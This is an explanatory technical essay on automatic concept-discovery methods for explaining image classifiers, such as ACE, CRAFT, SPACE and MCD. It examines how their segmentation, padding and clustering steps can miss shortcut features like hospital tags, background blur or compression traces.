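# Automatic concept discovery for image classifiers, and the image features it misses

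## What a concept explanation is, and what it is meant to reveal

Automatic concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining how a trained image classifier reaches its decisions. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra", "police van" or a grade of arthritis. The methods take many images of one class, cut them into pieces, group the pieces that the network represents alike, and score how much each group matters to the class. A person then reads the groups as an explanation. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). They concluded from its output that one widely used network recognises police vans by the tyres and the police logo.

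Much of the demand for such explanations comes from a worry that a classifier can be right for bad reasons. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, shortly before a hospital starts to use it. Without her knowledge, the network relies on a hospital tag printed in the images. Testing its accuracy on more X-rays with the same tags would not reveal this, but an explanation might if it showed her the tag.

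### From pixels to a class score

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as an example. ResNet50, a common 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, classifies the picture as "shovel".

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer combines the numbers of neighbouring pixels into a new list of numbers, and each later layer combines the numbers from the layer before it. The numbers that a layer computes for an image, or for a piece of one, are its activations. Training adjusts the network's weights until the final output agrees with the labels, but nobody decides in advance what the activations should represent. They are not arbitrary, though. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained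 simple linear classifiers on the activations of successive layers. These classifiers could identify colours at every depth, but they identified people and objects more accurately in the later layers.

The last layer produces one score for each class, called a logit. ImageNet classifiers of this kind have 1,000 classes, so they produce 1,000 logits, which a final formula turns into probabilities. The largest logit for the astronaut image is for "shovel".

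Concept-based methods usually split this chain at one layer. Fel and colleagues write the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g maps the image x to the activations of the chosen layer and h maps those activations to the output. With this split, we can ask separately whether g encodes a given image feature in the activations and whether h uses it. The activations can encode many features that have no effect on the predicted class.

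### The "where" and the "what"

A saliency map, an older kind of explanation, is a heatmap laid over the image that shows how much each pixel matters to the class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed an early one. In the gradient version, the value at each pixel is the derivative ∂z/∂x, where z is the class score (the logit) and x is the pixel's value, so a bright spot means that a slight change there would shift the score. Other versions perturb parts of the image and record how the output changes.

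For the astronaut, a heatmap of this kind highlights part of the picture but doesn't make "shovel" any less puzzling. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer example. Its heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the classification depended on the colour of these parts, their shape, or both. Heatmaps for other birds also nearly always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. Researchers say, figuratively, that a heatmap shows where the network looks but not what it sees there. "Looking" means that some pixels affect the logit, and "seeing" refers to whichever property of those pixels produced the effect.

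People fill the gap with guesses, which can be poor. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption had each been. Participants correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This was a small test with two kinds of map and an artificial dataset. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test with 1,150 participants, in which how much heatmaps helped people understand a system varied widely across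 three realistic scenarios. Heatmaps therefore help sometimes, but they help least when the important location is obvious and it is unclear which property the classifier uses there.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers turned to concepts to explain what a classifier responds to in an image. For the astronaut misclassified as a shovel, the method of Fel and colleagues picks out two groups of image crops as the main influences on the decision. They call one group "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels, and the other "ski pants", which people wear when they shovel snow. These concepts may help explain the error, because lunar soil and a padded suit resemble things that appear with shovels.

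The word "concept" can refer either to a pattern in the network's activations that pieces of many images share, or to the handful of those pieces shown to the viewer. *What is Missing?* (2026) follows existing discovery methods in defining a concept as a set of input patterns, and adds that these are typically assumed to be semantically related, as pictures of dog snouts are. People make this assumption to help with interpretation. It is safer to treat the concept as the pattern in the activations, and the example pieces as the means by which people come to understand it. People also name the concepts. Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their own subjective understanding of the examples, and Ghorbani and colleagues say much the same of theirs.

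Ghorbani and colleagues thought a concept was hard to define precisely, and instead set three requirements: meaningfulness, coherency and importance. An example of a meaningful concept must mean something on its own, and different people must attach similar meanings to it. A patch containing a texture or part of an object would qualify, unlike a single pixel. Examples of a coherent concept must look similar to one another and different from examples of other concepts. All examples of "black and white striped", for instance, have stripes. A concept is important for a class if its presence is necessary for correctly predicting that class's images.

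Meaningfulness and coherency depend on human judgment, so Ghorbani and colleagues checked both with questionnaires. Importance depends on what the classifier computes, so they checked it by adding and removing image segments (regions that an algorithm had cut out) and recording the classifier's accuracy. A pattern may strongly affect the classifier's output even though people see nothing in common among its examples. Such a pattern is a bad concept by these requirements, however accurately it reflects the computation.

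In ACE, no person sorts the pieces. The method treats two pieces as similar if their activations are close, using the network as a stand-in for human perception. Some of the resulting groups looked incoherent. One possible cause that Ghorbani and colleagues consider is that pieces with similar activations do not always look similar to people. They report that no incoherent group ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 ImageNet classes they examined. This is reassuring about those classes and that network, but it is weaker evidence about a classifier that depends on something people cannot see, because the experiments did not deliberately include one.

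Their illustration of importance also contains a slip. They write that the object to be predicted is necessary, while the background colour is not. That is true of the task, but it may not be true of a particular classifier, and the engineer with the X-rays needs to find out whether it is. Fel and colleagues are more guarded, and warn that the concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses.

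### Concepts that people supply and concepts that a method finds

In the first concept methods, a person had to provide the concept. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" with TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, and TCAV returns a score for the influence of stripes on that class. Just 30 or so pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tried.

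The drawback is that people can test only the concepts they think of. Ghorbani and colleagues automate the search for this reason, because the possible concepts are unlimited, it is sometimes unclear what kinds to consider, and people may fail to choose the right ones. The engineer with the X-rays would find it harder to suspect the hospital tag than to measure its influence once she did.

Discovery methods select concepts automatically, so they can find ones that few people would have thought to test. When Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on ImageNet's basketball class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They then checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

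Automatic discovery can, however, miss concepts that a person could supply. A person can supply any concept that a set of images has in common, including, according to Adebayo and colleagues, low-frequency signals and dimensions of colour. An analyst who suspected that a classifier relied on blur could therefore collect blurred images and test for it, though the resulting score might not be reliable. ACE instead starts from pieces of images. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only concepts that are present as groups of pixels, and that more complex or abstract ones may be hard to extract automatically.

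### Shortcuts, and three ways of being imperceptible

The hospital tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday example. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can do well at recognising cows by detecting grass, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

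Researchers define shortcut features differently, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test images of the same kind as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. Adebayo and colleagues call a signal spurious if it has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data, which someone who knows the subject must ultimately judge. Both tests require someone to have a particular feature in mind, since a researcher would think to collect images of cows on beaches only after suspecting that the classifier relies on grass.

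Grass is an easy case for concept discovery. It fills a region that an algorithm can cut out, patches of it look alike, and anyone who sees them at the top of a list for "cow" will know that something is wrong. Other shortcuts are harder to detect. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns, fine variations from pixel to pixel, that are almost invisible to the human eye. Adebayo and colleagues judge that ACE would find a hospital tag if its segmentation algorithm could, but would miss background blur and "other visually imperceptible features".

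That phrase conflates three properties. A feature may have no location, meaning that it isn't confined to one part of the image. People may not notice it when they look at the image. Or they may be unable to name it, even if they can tell that something is there. A feature can have some of these properties without the others.

| Feature | Has a location | People notice it unprompted | People can name it from the image |
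|---|---|---|---|
| Grass around a cow | yes | yes | yes |
| Sepia tint over a whole photograph | no | yes | yes |
| Unfamiliar texture on one object | yes | yes | no |
| Blurred background | yes | often not | yes, once someone points it out |
| Faint pattern across all pixels | no | no | no |

Of the signals that Adebayo and colleagues class as "non-visible", background blur fits the label worst. They describe all their signals, including blur, as spatially localised, and the blur covers the background and stops at the edge of the subject. A viewer who is told about the blur can usually see it and name it. People overlook it because photographs often have soft backgrounds and viewers look at the subject. The experimenters chose the label "non-visible" themselves rather than basing it on a test of what people perceive.

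A faint pattern spread over every pixel is imperceptible on all three counts. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies similar patterns that arise in ordinary images: the traces that JPEG compression, sharpening and the camera leave in the pixels, which it describes as largely invisible to the human eye. A viewer can't point to a region that contains the trace or put a name to it. The researchers can name the traces only because they set the compression or because the image file records the camera and its settings, and a viewer can't see this information in the picture.

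Each of these properties can undermine a concept explanation at a different point. A method that cuts images into regions has trouble isolating a feature that has no location. If people do not notice the feature, they may be shown the right pieces but interpret them as pictures of something else, such as a lawn or a wall. If the feature has no name, they may dismiss the pieces as incoherent. The classifier can still use such a feature, because a feature that changes the activations can change the logits, wherever it lies in the image and whatever people would call it. Can a method that explains a classifier by showing people pieces of images reveal a feature that no piece displays?

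## Cutting images into candidate concepts

ACE begins with 50 training images of one class, which Ghorbani and colleagues picked at random. It cuts each image three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, so one image yields about 145 segments and the class about 7,250. Each segment is a candidate for the next step, grouping. If no segment isolates a pattern, the pattern can enter a concept only along with whatever else is in the segments that contain it.

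### How SLIC draws the borders

Ghorbani and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms and chose SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) for its speed and performance. SLIC, which Achanta and colleagues described in 2012, divides an image into superpixels, small connected regions of similar colour. It adapts k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps. In SLIC, each pixel is a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position.

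For an image of N pixels and a target of k segments, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k). It then measures the distance D between each pixel and the centres near it:

D = √( d_c² + (m · d_s / S)² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is the compactness setting, which controls how much position counts relative to colour. SLIC measures colour on a scale designed so that equal differences look about equally large to people. It assigns each pixel to the centre with the smallest D, and a final pass merges stray fragments into their neighbours.

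Suppose a pixel lies at the edge of a brown cow on a lawn. Inception-V3, the classifier that Ghorbani and colleagues explained, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a target of 50 segments gives a spacing of about 42 pixels. Let m be 20, the value that Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) used in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* when they compared ACE with their own method. One segment centre lies on the grass, 12 pixels away, with a colour difference of 30, so D ≈ 30.5. Another lies on the cow, 35 pixels away, with a colour difference of 4, so D ≈ 17.1. The pixel joins the cow segment because D is smaller, although the grass centre is much closer. In the middle of the lawn the colour hardly changes, so segments depend on position and their borders roughly follow a grid.

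Posada-Moreno and colleagues also set the parameter sigma to 1.0. In common SLIC software, this smooths the image slightly before clustering, so fine variation between pixels has little effect on where the segment borders fall. The segments themselves still contain that variation.

### Why ACE cuts each image three times

SLIC requires the number of segments to be set in advance, regardless of what the image shows. With 80 segments, each covers 1.25% of the image on average, and with 15, each covers 6.7%. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the small segments to capture colours and textures and the larger ones to capture parts and whole objects. Their results include concepts as simple as the colour blue and as complex as a human face.

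The choice of resolution can determine whether a feature appears at all. Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran ACE on photographs of metal nuts, some with coloured marks that a classifier had learned to recognise. High-scoring concepts with red marks appeared when they cut each image into 15 or 200 segments, but no concept with the marks appeared at 50, though they also varied the compactness and the number of groups between some of these runs. Combining several resolutions is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't produce segments of every size. SLIC compares a pixel only with nearby centres, so even when an image is cut into just 15 segments, each can span only about half the image's width. A background that fills most of a photograph is therefore always split into several pieces.

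Ghorbani and colleagues used SLIC superpixels knowing that some segments would be meaningless or would contain several things at once. Neural networks trained for segmentation would have produced more meaningful segments, but they needed more computation, and most could not segment an image at several resolutions.

### Fitting a segment into a full-size input

Inception-V3 accepts only a full rectangle of pixels, but a superpixel usually has an irregular outline. In the main text, Ghorbani and colleagues describe resizing each segment to the required size "disregarding aspect ratio". In the appendix, they describe resizing it by padding with a grey value of 117.5, which the network's preprocessing turns into zero. Read literally, these are different operations, because padding alone would leave a small, undistorted segment on a large grey background, while resizing would enlarge and stretch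 it.

ACE probably both pads and resizes each segment. According to Posada-Moreno and colleagues, it pads the segment to a rectangle and then enlarges the rectangle by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence of cropping, padding and resizing. The main text of the ACE paper also warns that the method works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and aspect ratio, which would matter little if segments kept their size.

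At the finest resolution, an average segment has the area of a square 33 pixels wide. Enlarging it stretches it about nine times in each direction, so stripes 3 pixels apart end up 27 pixels apart. A segment 80 pixels wide and 20 high is stretched almost four times in width and fifteen times in height, which turns a round spot into a tall ellipse. Interpolation adds no detail, so the enlarged segment also looks blurrier than the original, which is a problem if the classifier responds to blur.

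Ghorbani and colleagues report that resizing works well in practice, based on a network trained on ImageNet, where the same kind of object appears at many sizes. Resizing is harder to justify for factory images, where the camera stays at a fixed distance from the product and the size of a hole can distinguish a defect from a normal feature. Nothing in such images would train a network to represent a hole and its ninefold enlargement alike.

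### Why no fill colour is neutral

A convolutional network, such as Inception-V3 or ResNet-50, slides small filters across a grid of numbers and needs a number at every position, so the area around a segment has to be filled. The grey fill is meant to represent an absence of content, but the network processes its zeros like any other numbers. The filters may therefore respond to an edge between the segment and the fill that was not in the photograph.

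In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recording ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions had little to do with its content. They also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first, so lost information is an unlikely explanation. The network's output depends on what replaces the missing part as well as on what remains, an effect they call missingness bias.

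Changing the colour doesn't remove the bias. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a method that ranks regions of an image by switching them off and on, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that grey did considerable damage, though less than black. The shape of the masked area also mattered. Blacking out randomly scattered squares reduced accuracy faster than blacking out the most relevant ones, because the relevant squares lie together and form a less maze-like pattern.

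A generative model could instead fill the gap with plausible content, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that it might restore the feature being tested, such as a dog's snout. Jain and colleagues confirmed that training the network on images with gaps greatly reduces the bias, but this produces a new network, and the engineer with the X-rays needs an explanation of the one she received.

Vision transformers largely avoid the problem. They divide an image into square patches, called tokens, and can process any subset of them, so a researcher can delete a patch without replacing it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of images that transformers still classify correctly after patches are deleted. ResNet-50 assigns the masked versions of these images to plausible but wrong classes.

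These experiments removed pieces from whole photographs, whereas ACE keeps one piece and surrounds it with grey, so they don't measure how often ACE groups segments by their fill or outline. But they make it likely that a padded segment's activations partly reflect its padding, especially when the segment is thin or ragged and fills little of its rectangle. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) describes a related method that reduces the raggedness. It measures each superpixel's irregularity as its perimeter divided by the square root of its area, and merges irregular or very small superpixels with the largest neighbour of similar hue. It still fills the rest of the rectangle, using the dataset's average colour.

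### Square pieces

Square pieces need no fill. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues take random square crops from the images and enlarge each to the network's input size. They argue that this is safer than padding because networks today commonly train on crops, so enlarged crops resemble their training inputs. Enlarging a crop preserves its proportions but changes its scale.

Fel and colleagues also choose their images differently, collecting those that the classifier assigns to the class, whatever label people gave them. A photograph of an empty meadow that the classifier labels "cow" would therefore contribute crops, and might reveal more than another correctly classified cow.

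The edges of a crop don't follow the contents of the image, so one crop can contain half a wheel, some road and a strip of sky. CRAFT handles this in the next step, matrix factorisation, which can describe one crop as a mixture of several concepts. Square crops work well for textures and other patterns that fill them, but a crop containing a whole object with an irregular outline always includes some of its surroundings.

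SPACE, which Posada-Moreno and colleagues designed for factory inspection, also cuts images into squares but preserves their scale. It lays a regular grid over each image and uses a saliency map to choose the most important tenth of the tiles. It then fills the network's input with side-by-side copies of each chosen tile instead of enlarging it. A hole 5 pixels wide stays 5 pixels wide, though the network receives many copies of it.

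One of three experiments comparing SPACE with ACE used a network that distinguished cracked concrete from sound concrete with 99.9% accuracy. In the example runs, SPACE returned a single concept each time, tiles with cracks, and gave it the highest possible importance score. About 80% of ACE's concepts showed ordinary concrete, and none scored above 0.61. A crack is a thin dark line, so an algorithm that places borders where brightness changes tends to cut along it and lose the context that makes it recognisable.

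The most instructive of the three used photographs of cast metal parts, 139 sound and 141 defective. The defects were mostly pinholes, tiny pores in the metal. SPACE found concepts with pinholes, but also concepts with a yellow line along one edge of the part or letters on its back. An expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The classifier had learned to use these differences as a shortcut. Some ACE concepts contained the yellow lines, but none specifically contained pinholes, so a reader of ACE's output could have concluded that the network ignored the defects.

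These comparisons favour SPACE, but they don't isolate the effect of cutting. SPACE also selects tiles by saliency and groups them with a different algorithm, and the researchers themselves judged which concepts matched the task. Repeating a tile also creates edges at the seams that weren't in the original image, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE on images that already have similar breaks. Results are also worse when the tiles are smaller than the relevant features.

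The saliency filter introduces a less obvious bias. It scores a tile by dividing the sum of its pixels' saliency values by the number of pixels with values above zero. A tile with 5 pixels at 0.9 therefore scores higher than one with 400 pixels at 0.3, although the second tile's total is far larger. Posada-Moreno and colleagues intended this preference for concentrated importance, which makes the choice of tiles less sensitive to noisy saliency maps. But the filter may also discard a weak signal spread over a whole region before any grouping begins.

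### Borders from the network's own activations

SLIC compares colours, but the later steps of ACE compare activations. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) object to this mismatch in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* and use activations to draw the segment borders too.

Their method starts at the last selected layer. Each position in that layer has its own list of activations, and a variant of SLIC that can work inside a given region groups positions with similar lists into a few large regions. The method then moves back one selected layer and divides each region again using that layer's activations. It repeats this until it has processed the earliest selected layer, choosing the number of divisions automatically at every stage.

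The segments therefore grow with depth. In ResNet50, the average segment covered 4.2% of the image at the earliest of four layers, and 11.9%, 23.9% and 47.9% at the next three. ACE's segments stayed near 2% at every layer, as expected from settings that divide the whole image three times, into 145 segments in total. Kowal and colleagues regard the growth as evidence that their segments' borders suit each layer, since an activation in a later layer depends on a larger area of the photograph. By the last layer, the networks typically had about two concepts for a class, one for the foreground and one for the background.

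The algorithm can now draw a border where people see no change of colour, if the network represents the two sides differently. A pattern that affects the activations equally everywhere does not produce a border.

Kowal and colleagues set everything outside a segment to zero, enlarge the segment to the input size and pass it through the network again. They could have reused the activations from the first pass, but each of those can contain information from outside the segment. The second pass removes that context, but the method doesn't correct for the zero fill, which may introduce missingness bias.

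### Learned outlines and layer-by-layer masking

Grobrügge and colleagues address the borders and the fill separately in HU-MCD (Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery). For the borders, they use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that outlines objects and their parts in almost any photograph. They apply it to 400 images of each class and use its finest division, but keep only masks that cover at least 1% of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is the area of a square about 22 pixels wide.

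Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clarity of their concepts to SAM's training on human-annotated outlines. The borders therefore follow how people divide a scene, rather than colour alone or the classifier's activations. This can expose a shortcut that has its own outline. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD returned human hands as a concept, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph.

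For the fill, Grobrügge and colleagues adapt layer masking, the technique that Balasubramanian and Feizi developed for convolutional networks. The segment stays in its place at its original size, and a mask m, with 1 inside the segment and 0 outside, travels through the network with the image x. A layer g whose filters are k cells wide becomes

g_m(x, m) = ( g(Pad_k(x, m)), MaxPool_k(m) )

The function Pad first sets everything outside the segment to zero. It then gives the cells just outside the border the average of their neighbours inside, and continues outwards ring by ring until the band is at least k cells wide. This avoids the sharp edge that a flat colour would create. The layer g then processes the padded image, and MaxPool updates the mask, setting a position to 1 if any input in its window belonged to the segment. The next layer repeats the process with the new image and mask.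 Near the end, where the network averages each feature over all positions, the method divides each average by the share of positions that the mask still covers, so that a segment's small size doesn't weaken its activations.

Balasubramanian and Feizi used this technique to remove up to half of an image in small random squares, and ResNet-50 still kept an accuracy above 70% on ImageNet. The technique thus lets a convolutional network ignore missing parts without retraining, much as a vision transformer does, though they found that transformers were still more robust.

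Because SAM's masks follow objects closely, Grobrügge and colleagues changed when the mask is applied. The first filters in ResNet50 are 7 pixels wide. If padding surrounded a neatly cut tyre with tyre-coloured pixels to that width, the result could be an even patch with no visible shape. They therefore apply the mask after the first layer has processed the original image, so its filters also cover a narrow band beyond the mask's border. If a mask covers more than 25% of the image, they shrink it by the width of the filter, because a large background segment would otherwise include the edge of the animal in front of it.

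They call this strategy pragmatic rather than flawless. It has two conflicting purposes. HU-MCD should preserve the shape of a tyre, which is evidence about what the network recognises, but hide the shape of an animal cut out of a background, which can reveal the class even after the animal is gone. This is why Balasubramanian and Feizi wanted the output to be independent of the mask's shape. The 25% rule separates the two cases by size, which will usually work but can't distinguish a large object from a large background.

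### What each cut can isolate

| Method | What decides the borders | What can easily become a candidate | What it tends to split, mix or drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Colour and position | Compact areas of similar colour | Thin lines and large backgrounds |
| CRAFT | Random position of a square | Textures and parts that fill a crop | Objects with irregular outlines |
| SPACE | A fixed grid, then saliency | Small features whose size matters | Features larger than a tile and weak, widespread signals |
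| Visual Concept Connectome | Differences in activations | Regions that the network represents differently | Patterns that affect all regions alike |
| HU-MCD | Learned object outlines | Objects, their parts and distinct surroundings | Anything below 1% of the image |

All five methods produce pieces that each have a location in the image. For their own method, Huang and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a natural image consists of concepts, each occupying a connected patch of pixels. A sepia tint over a whole photograph breaks this assumption, because no piece contains the tint alone. Depending on how the method groups pieces, the tint can still become a concept if pieces from tinted photographs have more similar activations than pieces that show the same object.

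## Grouping pieces into concepts

ACE passes the roughly 7,250 segments of one class through Inception-V3 and records each segment's activations at a late layer, mixed_8. It treats these activations as the coordinates of a point and measures the similarity of two segments by the straight-line distance between their points. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on earlier research in which such distances in a network's final layers matched people's judgments of similarity well. Earlier layers suit textures and colours and later ones suit objects, so the researchers compared several layers and judged mixed_8 the best compromise.

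### Clusters and filters in ACE

ACE groups the points using k-means with K = 25. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that determine the number of clusters automatically. One of them, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge.

In each cluster, ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre. It then drops clusters that are too rare or too small. With 50 images, a cluster survives if it meets at least one of three rules:

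- Its segments come from more than half of the images (at least 26).
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images (at least 13), and it has more than 50 segments.
- It has more than 100 segments.

Trimming leaves at most 40 segments in each cluster, so ACE must count a cluster's segments before trimming it. An average cluster starts with 290 segments, enough to pass the filters on size alone. The third rule would keep a cluster of 101 segments from a single photograph, although the filters are meant to remove patterns that occur in only one or a few images. Trimming discards far more segments than the filters do. It leaves at most 1,000 segments across the 25 clusters, so at least 86% of the segments never appear in an explanation.

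A small example shows the whole procedure. Take four photographs of cows and a layer with just two activations, and suppose that k-means with K = 3 finds these clusters:

| Cluster | Activations of its segments | Centre | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 8), (1, 9), (2, 8), (2, 10), (4, 5) | (2, 8) | all four |
| Grass | (8, 2), (9, 1), (9, 3), (10, 2) | (9, 2) | all four |
| Fence | (7, 8), (8, 9), (9, 7) | (8, 8) | one |

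The segment at (4, 5) straddles the edge of a cow and contains both fur and grass. It lies 3.6 from the fur centre, 5.0 from the fence centre and 5.8 from the grass centre, so it joins the fur cluster. If we then keep only the four segments nearest each centre, we drop it. With four photographs, ACE keeps a cluster only if it has segments from more than two photographs, more than four segments from more than one photograph, or more than eight segments in total. The fence cluster has three segments from one photograph, so ACE drops it.

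None of these steps uses the class score. If the classifier relied heavily on that fence, ACE would still drop the cluster, because it scores importance only for the clusters it keeps.

Clustering can also split what people regard as one concept. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or a better method would merge them.

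### Describing a piece as a mixture

In ACE, a segment belongs to one cluster or to none, which suits the segment of fur and grass badly. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clusters with mixtures. Their method, ICE, arranges the activations in a matrix A and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

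A ≈ UW

Each row of A holds the activations of one item, such as an image crop. Each row of W is a concept, stored as a direction in the activations. Each row of U lists how much of every concept the corresponding item contains. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of finding U and W, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) performed best in their computational and human tests. NMF minimises

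½ ‖A − UW‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

where ‖A − UW‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to one another, and one concept can't cancel another. The method needs activations that are never negative, which many networks guarantee by setting negative values to zero.

Suppose that W has two rows, the fur centre (2, 8) and the grass centre (9, 2). The segment that ACE discarded is then sensibly described as 0.54 parts fur and 0.32 parts grass, since 0.54 × (2, 8) + 0.32 × (9, 2) ≈ (4, 5). But the same two concepts also reproduce the fence centre, (8, 8), as 0.82 parts fur and 0.71 parts grass. The reconstruction is exact, although neither concept represents a fence. Such coincidences are less likely in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of activations, but any factorisation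 with few concepts can represent a distinct pattern as a mixture of others.

Researchers can at least measure what a factorisation loses by multiplying U by W and comparing the result with A, which is why Zhang and colleagues call their explanations invertible. Fel and colleagues criticise ACE for discarding outliers without such a check.

CRAFT also uses NMF, but it averages each crop's activations over all positions, so each row of A describes one crop. In ICE, each row describes a single position in the layer's grid of activations. Fel and colleagues object that ICE therefore treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023), which describes ICE as stacking the positions of all the images together and looking for shared directions. A convolutional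 network applies the same filters everywhere, so grass should produce similar activations wherever it appears.

For the class "chain saw", CRAFT's concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To find these concepts in a new photograph, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves only for the new row of U.

### CRAFT's return to earlier layers

A classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, and Fel and colleagues argue that its representations of images from the same class become more alike with each layer. Concepts distinct in an earlier layer can merge into one, whose image crops then seem to have nothing in common.

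CRAFT handles such a concept by factoring it again at an earlier layer. It ranks the crops by their entries in the concept's column of U and selects the top 10%. It runs these crops through the network only as far as the earlier layer, builds a new matrix A from their activations and applies NMF to it. The rows of the new W are sub-concepts. If one of them is still unclear, the analyst can repeat the process another layer back. Fel and colleagues point out that the usual first step works the same way, because it takes images that share a predicted class and decomposes their activations at the layer before the output.

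This recursion makes ACE less dependent on one layer, which is useful if earlier layers represent textures and colours better. But the analyst chooses which concepts to divide, and is likely to choose those that look confusing. A concept whose crops all show lawns looks clear, so the analyst has little reason to divide it, even if the network responds to something else the lawns share. The recursion also has no starting point for finding a pattern that no late concept captures.

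### Concepts with more than one direction

NMF represents a concept as a single direction, so the concept can be stronger or weaker but can't vary in any other way. Vielhaben and colleagues allow more variety. In MCD, a concept is a subspace, the set of all vectors that we can build from a few basis vectors:

C = { a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_d c_d }

This is a line when d = 1 and a plane when d = 2. A plane could hold, for example, wheels that differ in two independent ways.

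MCD passes whole images through the network instead of cutting them into pieces. It treats the list of activations at each position of the chosen layer as a vector, and groups a random sample of these vectors by sparse subspace clustering. The algorithm aims to write each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. For example, (2, 3, 0) equals 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 5, 0), so these three vectors belong together. The vector (2, 3, 2) is closer to (2, 3, 0) than the other two are, but no combination of the three can produce it because they all end in 0. K-means would tend to group (2, 3, 2) with (2, 3, 0) because they are close, whereas subspace clustering can group the first three because they lie in the same plane.

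Spectral clustering uses the weights in these combinations as links between vectors and divides the vectors into groups with strong internal links. MCD removes vectors that need unusually large weights, treating them as outliers. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to each group. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and the leading directions become the concept's basis. Any part of the activations that no concept covers goes into a remainder. In an example for the class "police van", the remainder contained mainly the background.

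Vielhaben and colleagues tested how many concepts were needed to cover half of a class's final-layer weights, a measure of completeness. Averaged over ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed 4.8 concepts with about 44 dimensions each, while PCA alone needed 147 one-dimensional concepts. They conclude that MCD's explanations are about 30 times more concise, but this counts a 44-dimensional subspace as one concept, and MCD used more dimensions in total than PCA, roughly 210. They also label the PCA version "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues had found that NMF worked better.

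The extra dimensions had a visible benefit. In a photograph of a golden retriever, MCD assigned the head and the fur to different concepts, while the versions that forced concepts to be perpendicular merged them. Training doesn't require a classifier to represent related parts of an animal as perpendicular directions in its activations.

HU-MCD applies the same two steps, subspace clustering and then PCA, to vectors that each describe one image segment outlined by the segmentation network SAM. Grobrügge and colleagues considered the usual choices of 10 or 25 concepts arbitrary and set the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. This adapts the number of concepts to the class, but the classifier may distinguish many more patterns than SAM outlines in a typical image.

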